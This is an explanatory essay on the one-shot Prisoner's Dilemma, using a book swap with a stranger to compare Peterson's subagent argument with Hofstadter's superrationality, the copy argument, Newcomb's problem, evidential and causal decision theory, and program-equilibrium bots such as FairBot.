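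### One meeting, many decisions

Kuhn reads Peterson as concerned with repeated anonymous games. On that reading, one could object that Peterson has changed the subject, because the debate about one-shot games is over what to do when nothing later depends on the choice. If your subagents cooperate only because they will meet again, Peterson has explained cooperation in a repeated game, where it was not in dispute.

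A fair reply is that the game with the stranger is still one-shot in the ordinary sense, since the later rounds take place inside you. Peterson's argument applies to a stranger you will never meet again, as his subtitle says, but only if you will face similar decisions later. If you are posting the last parcel of your life and expect no similar choices, δ is close to zero for your subagents too.

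Treating tips, borrowed umbrellas and book swaps as rounds of the same game raises δ, but it also groups small temptations with large ones. Suppose that just before one swap you discover that your book is a valuable first edition, so that keeping it would be worth *x* to your acquisitive subagent instead of 3, while an ordinary swap is still worth 2. With δ at 0.9, insisting brings *x* now and 9 from the deadlock that follows, while keeping to the compromise brings 20. The compromise therefore breaks down if *x* is more than 11. Someone could deal honestly with strangers for years and still cheat one when the gain was large enough.

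Kuhn finds the model suggestive for corporations and governments, which avoid some of the earlier difficulties. A company's departments have staff and budgets, can block one another's plans, and usually outlast the company's dealings with any one customer. Suppose a building firm is working for a homeowner who will never hire it again. Its finance department wants cheap materials, and its engineers want better ones than the contract requires. Like the trade and foreign ministries, they may compromise, and the firm then builds what the homeowner paid for.

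The thrift-and-comfort problem can arise in a firm too. If the engineers' bonuses also depend on the profit from each job, both departments gain from using cheap materials, and good relations between them don't help the homeowner.

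## How does the argument differ from superrationality and from cooperating with a copy?

Peterson's argument for posting your book has little to do with how the stranger decides. Two older arguments both start from the thought that the stranger may decide in much the same way as you. If so, the stranger is more likely to post if you post than if you keep, whereas the calculation in favour of keeping the book assumed that the chance was the same either way. When the two choices tend to match, people who post will usually end up with 2, and people who keep will usually end up with 1.

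### Hofstadter's superrational players

*Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985) compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to an arithmetic problem. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone settles what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it must give the same answer to every ideal reasoner in the same position. Such players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. In the book swap, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so they should cooperate.

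Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea, which is older than the name, to an argument that Rapoport made in the 1960s.

The argument does not require your choice to affect anyone else's. Hofstadter asks you to imagine a pile of sealed envelopes on your desk, each containing someone else's answer to the same sum. You have written 49, but you notice your mistake and change it to 39. You now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes, but you don't think their contents have changed. Deciding to cooperate likewise changes what you should expect the other player to have done, without changing what they did.

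Superrational players need not be kind, since each may care only about their own payoff. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends a telegram, provided that only one person does. If all twenty reason alike and all send one, nobody wins, and if all hold back, nobody wins either. Hofstadter's solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up, which gives each player a chance of just under 2 per cent. Dice don't help in the book swap. If you and the stranger each post with the same chance *r*, you can each expect

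2*r*² + 3*r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² = 1 + *r*

which is highest when *r* is 1 and both of you are certain to post.

But symmetry alone does not show that cooperating is right. If the dominance argument is sound, all ideal reasoners will accept it and defect, so their choices will also match. Hofstadter agrees that the choices match either way, but his argument also requires each player to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection as if choosing between them. Defenders of defection reject that step.

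### Twenty friends and a letter

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the Prisoner's Dilemma on twenty friends, with money from *Scientific American*. Each had to phone him with either C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and if only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. He explained in his letter that everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, and that a sole defector would get $95. He asked them to make as much money as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others or consulting anyone.

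Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate, and he thought some who did had the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Dennett and Brenner cared about more than the dollars, so they may not have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

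A defector, Scott Buresh, came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, and noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he correctly expected six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, and defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others' choices but treated those choices as fixed when he made his own. If all twenty had followed his calculation to the end, nobody would have cooperated.

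The trial provides little evidence about how superrational players would behave, because the friends had no assurance that any of the others were superrational. Hofstadter later wished he had told them that all the players were very rational and that they should ignore guilt and morality. The trial is better evidence about the position of someone swapping books with a stranger. Even among people Hofstadter considered about equally bright, few seem to have reasoned as he did, and someone who did could not have counted on the others to do the same.

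### Playing against a copy

The copy argument does not require ideal reasoners. Kuhn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lawrence Davis, who presented a version of it sympathetically in 1977. In the extreme case, the other player is a replica of you, so you are both bound to make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and you prefer mutual cooperation. This holds even if you and your replica reason badly, because you would both make the same mistakes.

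The philosopher David Lewis connected this case to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. Badici (2023) explains the connection in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if they expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if they expected you to take both. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the closed box, but usually only people who take the closed box alone find the million in it.

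The book swap has the same structure. Your own book is like the open box, because keeping it guarantees you a value of 1. The stranger's parcel is like the closed box, because it brings you either 2 or nothing. If the stranger is a copy of you, their choice can serve as a prediction of yours. The stranger faces the same problem, with your parcel as the closed box. Lewis therefore described the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1979 as two Newcomb problems side by side.

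### Evidence or causes?

Two theories of rational choice lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. In evidential decision theory, your choice counts as evidence about the rest of the situation, including what the other player does, so you should pick the option with the best expected results, given that you picked it.

Let *p* be the chance that the stranger chooses as you do, whichever choice you make. If you post your book, there is a chance *p* that the stranger posts too and you get 2, and otherwise you get 0. If you keep it, there is a chance *p* that the stranger also keeps theirs and you get 1, and otherwise you get 3. Your expected payoffs are therefore:

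Posting: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*

Keeping: 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

Posting is better when 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, or when *p* is above 3/4. If *p* is 0.9, posting is worth 1.8 and keeping is worth 1.2. If *p* is 0.6, posting is worth 1.2 and keeping is worth 1.8.

With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is

*p* > (*T* − *S*)/[(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)]

The threshold is lower when mutual cooperation is much better than mutual defection. For Hofstadter's dollar payoffs, it is 5/7, or about 0.71. In Lewis's version, with a million dollars at stake and only a thousand to gain by defecting, it is 0.5005. Badici gives a case in which the closed box holds at most $1,100, and the threshold there is about 0.95.

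The evidential argument works only if the stranger is likely to post if you post and likely to keep their book if you keep yours. Being confident that your choices will match isn't enough, because two players may be nearly certain to act alike for unrelated reasons, as the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1985. Suppose you and the stranger each post 99 times in 100, independently of each other. Your choices will match about 98 per cent of the time. But if you kept your book, the stranger would still be 99 per cent likely to post, so you could expect 2.98 by keeping and 1.98 by posting.

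Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes. Posting your book does not cause the stranger to post theirs, so the chance that they post must be the same in both calculations. Keeping your book is therefore better by 1, as in the original dominance argument, however alike the two of you are.

A causal theorist can admit that people who post to their copies get 2 and people who keep get 1. They argue that if you and your copy both keep, you would have got 0 by posting, because your copy would still have kept its parcel. The evidential theorist replies that your choice should be guided by what you have every reason to expect beforehand, which is 2 if you post and 1 if you keep. Kuhn notes that philosophers are still committed to each view.

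In experiments, real twins cooperate more often than strangers in Prisoner's Dilemmas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but nothing suggests that they do so by reasoning about how alike they are. They may cooperate because they care more about each other.

Peterson's argument does not depend on which decision theory is right. When your acquisitive subagent insists on keeping the book, the generous subagent retaliates in later swaps. Insisting causes this retaliation, so even a subagent that followed causal decision theory would take it into account.

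### Does likeness change the game?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the copy argument replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with an easier problem. To treat the other player's choice as a prediction of your own, he argued, you must be highly confident that the two of you will choose alike. You then can't take seriously the two outcomes in which you choose differently, where one player gets 3 and the other gets 0. That leaves a choice between 2 if you both cooperate and 1 if you both defect. Bermúdez concluded that players who think this way cannot believe they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

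Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. A reliability just above 0.5005 is enough in Lewis's version, and a player who assumes only that much can take all four outcomes seriously. An evidential theorist can say the same about the book swap. If *p* is 0.8, posting is worth 1.6 and keeping 1.4, and there is still a one in five chance that the two players will choose differently. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also rejects Bermúdez's objection.

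This reply does not cover an exact copy, for whom *p* is 1. But if Bermúdez is right about that case, his objection also undermines the dominance argument for defecting. That argument holds the copy's choice fixed while you change yours, so it relies on the same two outcomes that he says you can't take seriously. His objection may show that two exact copies are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it gives them no reason to defect.

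Bermúdez raised another objection in a chapter of the collection that Peterson edited. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, he argues, each player chooses with the other's choice in mind, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem only responds to one player and has no stake in the result. Badici answers that a predictor can have a preference too, since it would rather be right than wrong. That makes the predictor more like a player, but a stranger who wants your book has a different sort of interest in what you do.

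Players who can inspect each other's reasoning don't have to guess how alike they are. Game theorists study this with computer programs that read each other's code before they play. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one extra space in the code would be enough to prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, the system can prove the statement itself. The design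 of the two FairBots guarantees that both will cooperate if there is a proof that they will, so by the theorem there is such a proof, and both cooperate. This works even if their programmers used different languages. As long as the proofs are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Causal decision theory can approve of submitting such a program, because the code you submit affects what the other program does.

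### When the reasons come apart

In the book swap, a stranger with a post-box number can't read your mind, so any reason to cooperate has to come from your similarity to the stranger or from your own later choices. The table shows when each gives you a reason to cooperate. The entries for Peterson's argument are based on the assumptions that your subagents' compromise is to cooperate and that, unless the case rules it out, they will face more choices of this kind. The entries for superrationality and the copy argument are based on the assumption that the evidential reasoning is sound.

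| Case | Superrationality and the copy argument | Peterson's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger reasons unlike you | No reason | Reason remains |
| This is the last such choice of your life | Reason remains if the stranger reasons like you | No reason |
| You have no inner conflict | Reason remains if the stranger reasons like you | No reason |
| You have already seen the stranger cooperate | No reason | Reason can remain |
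| The stranger is an exact copy you meet once | Strongest reason | The likeness adds nothing |

Suppose the stranger posts books out of lifelong habit and never thinks about game theory. Your decision is then no evidence about theirs, so superrationality and the copy argument give you no reason to post. Peterson's argument still gives you a reason, because your subagents will have to deal with each other next time.

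His argument does need the stranger to be fairly reliable, though. In the earlier example, your subagents expected the stranger's book to arrive. Suppose instead that each stranger posts with chance *q*, and that the generous subagent's payoffs stay the same. For the acquisitive subagent, an ordinary swap is now worth 2*q* on average, keeping the book 1 + 2*q*, and calling off the swap 1. When δ is 0.9, keeping to the compromise is worth 20*q* in total, while cheating is worth 1 + 2*q* now and 9 from the cancelled swaps that follow. The compromise therefore holds if

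20*q* ≥ 10 + 2*q*

which gives *q* ≥ 5/9. If strangers cheat about half the time or more, the acquisitive subagent has no reason to keep to the compromise. The stranger's honesty matters to Peterson's argument, but it makes no difference whether they reach their decision in the same way as you.

Suppose you are deciding whether to post the last parcel of your life, to someone who thinks very much as you do. Peterson's argument then gives you no reason to post it, but if *p* is 0.9, the evidential rule still favours posting by 1.8 to 1.2. The same is true if you want only books and have never felt any conflict about cheating. No part of you would punish cheating, but you can still recognise that a person like you is probably making the same choice.

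The evidential and symmetry arguments for cooperating both fail if you see the other player's move before you choose. If the stranger's book arrives before you have posted yours, your choice is no longer evidence about theirs. You will get 3 by keeping your book and 2 by posting it, so the evidential rule now favours keeping. Hofstadter's argument from symmetry no longer applies either, because you have seen the stranger's move, while the stranger had to decide without seeing yours.

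Kuhn recounts a similar problem described by David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens first would gain nothing by returning the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. On Peterson's account, a farmer who had already been helped might still return the favour, because the part of him that cares about fairness could otherwise cause conflict the next time he owed one. In the book swap, the early arrival of the stranger's parcel makes the current swap worth more to the acquisitive subagent, but by the same amount whether it keeps to the compromise or cheats, so the compromise still depends on how reliable later strangers are.

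An exact copy of you has the same subagents and the same inner compromise, so if you both expect many more swaps with other people, Peterson's argument gives each of you a reason to post. It would give you the same reason with an equally reliable stranger. If neither of you will ever face such a choice again, your subagents deadlock and each of you ends up with a book worth 1, whereas under the evidential rule you both post and get 2.
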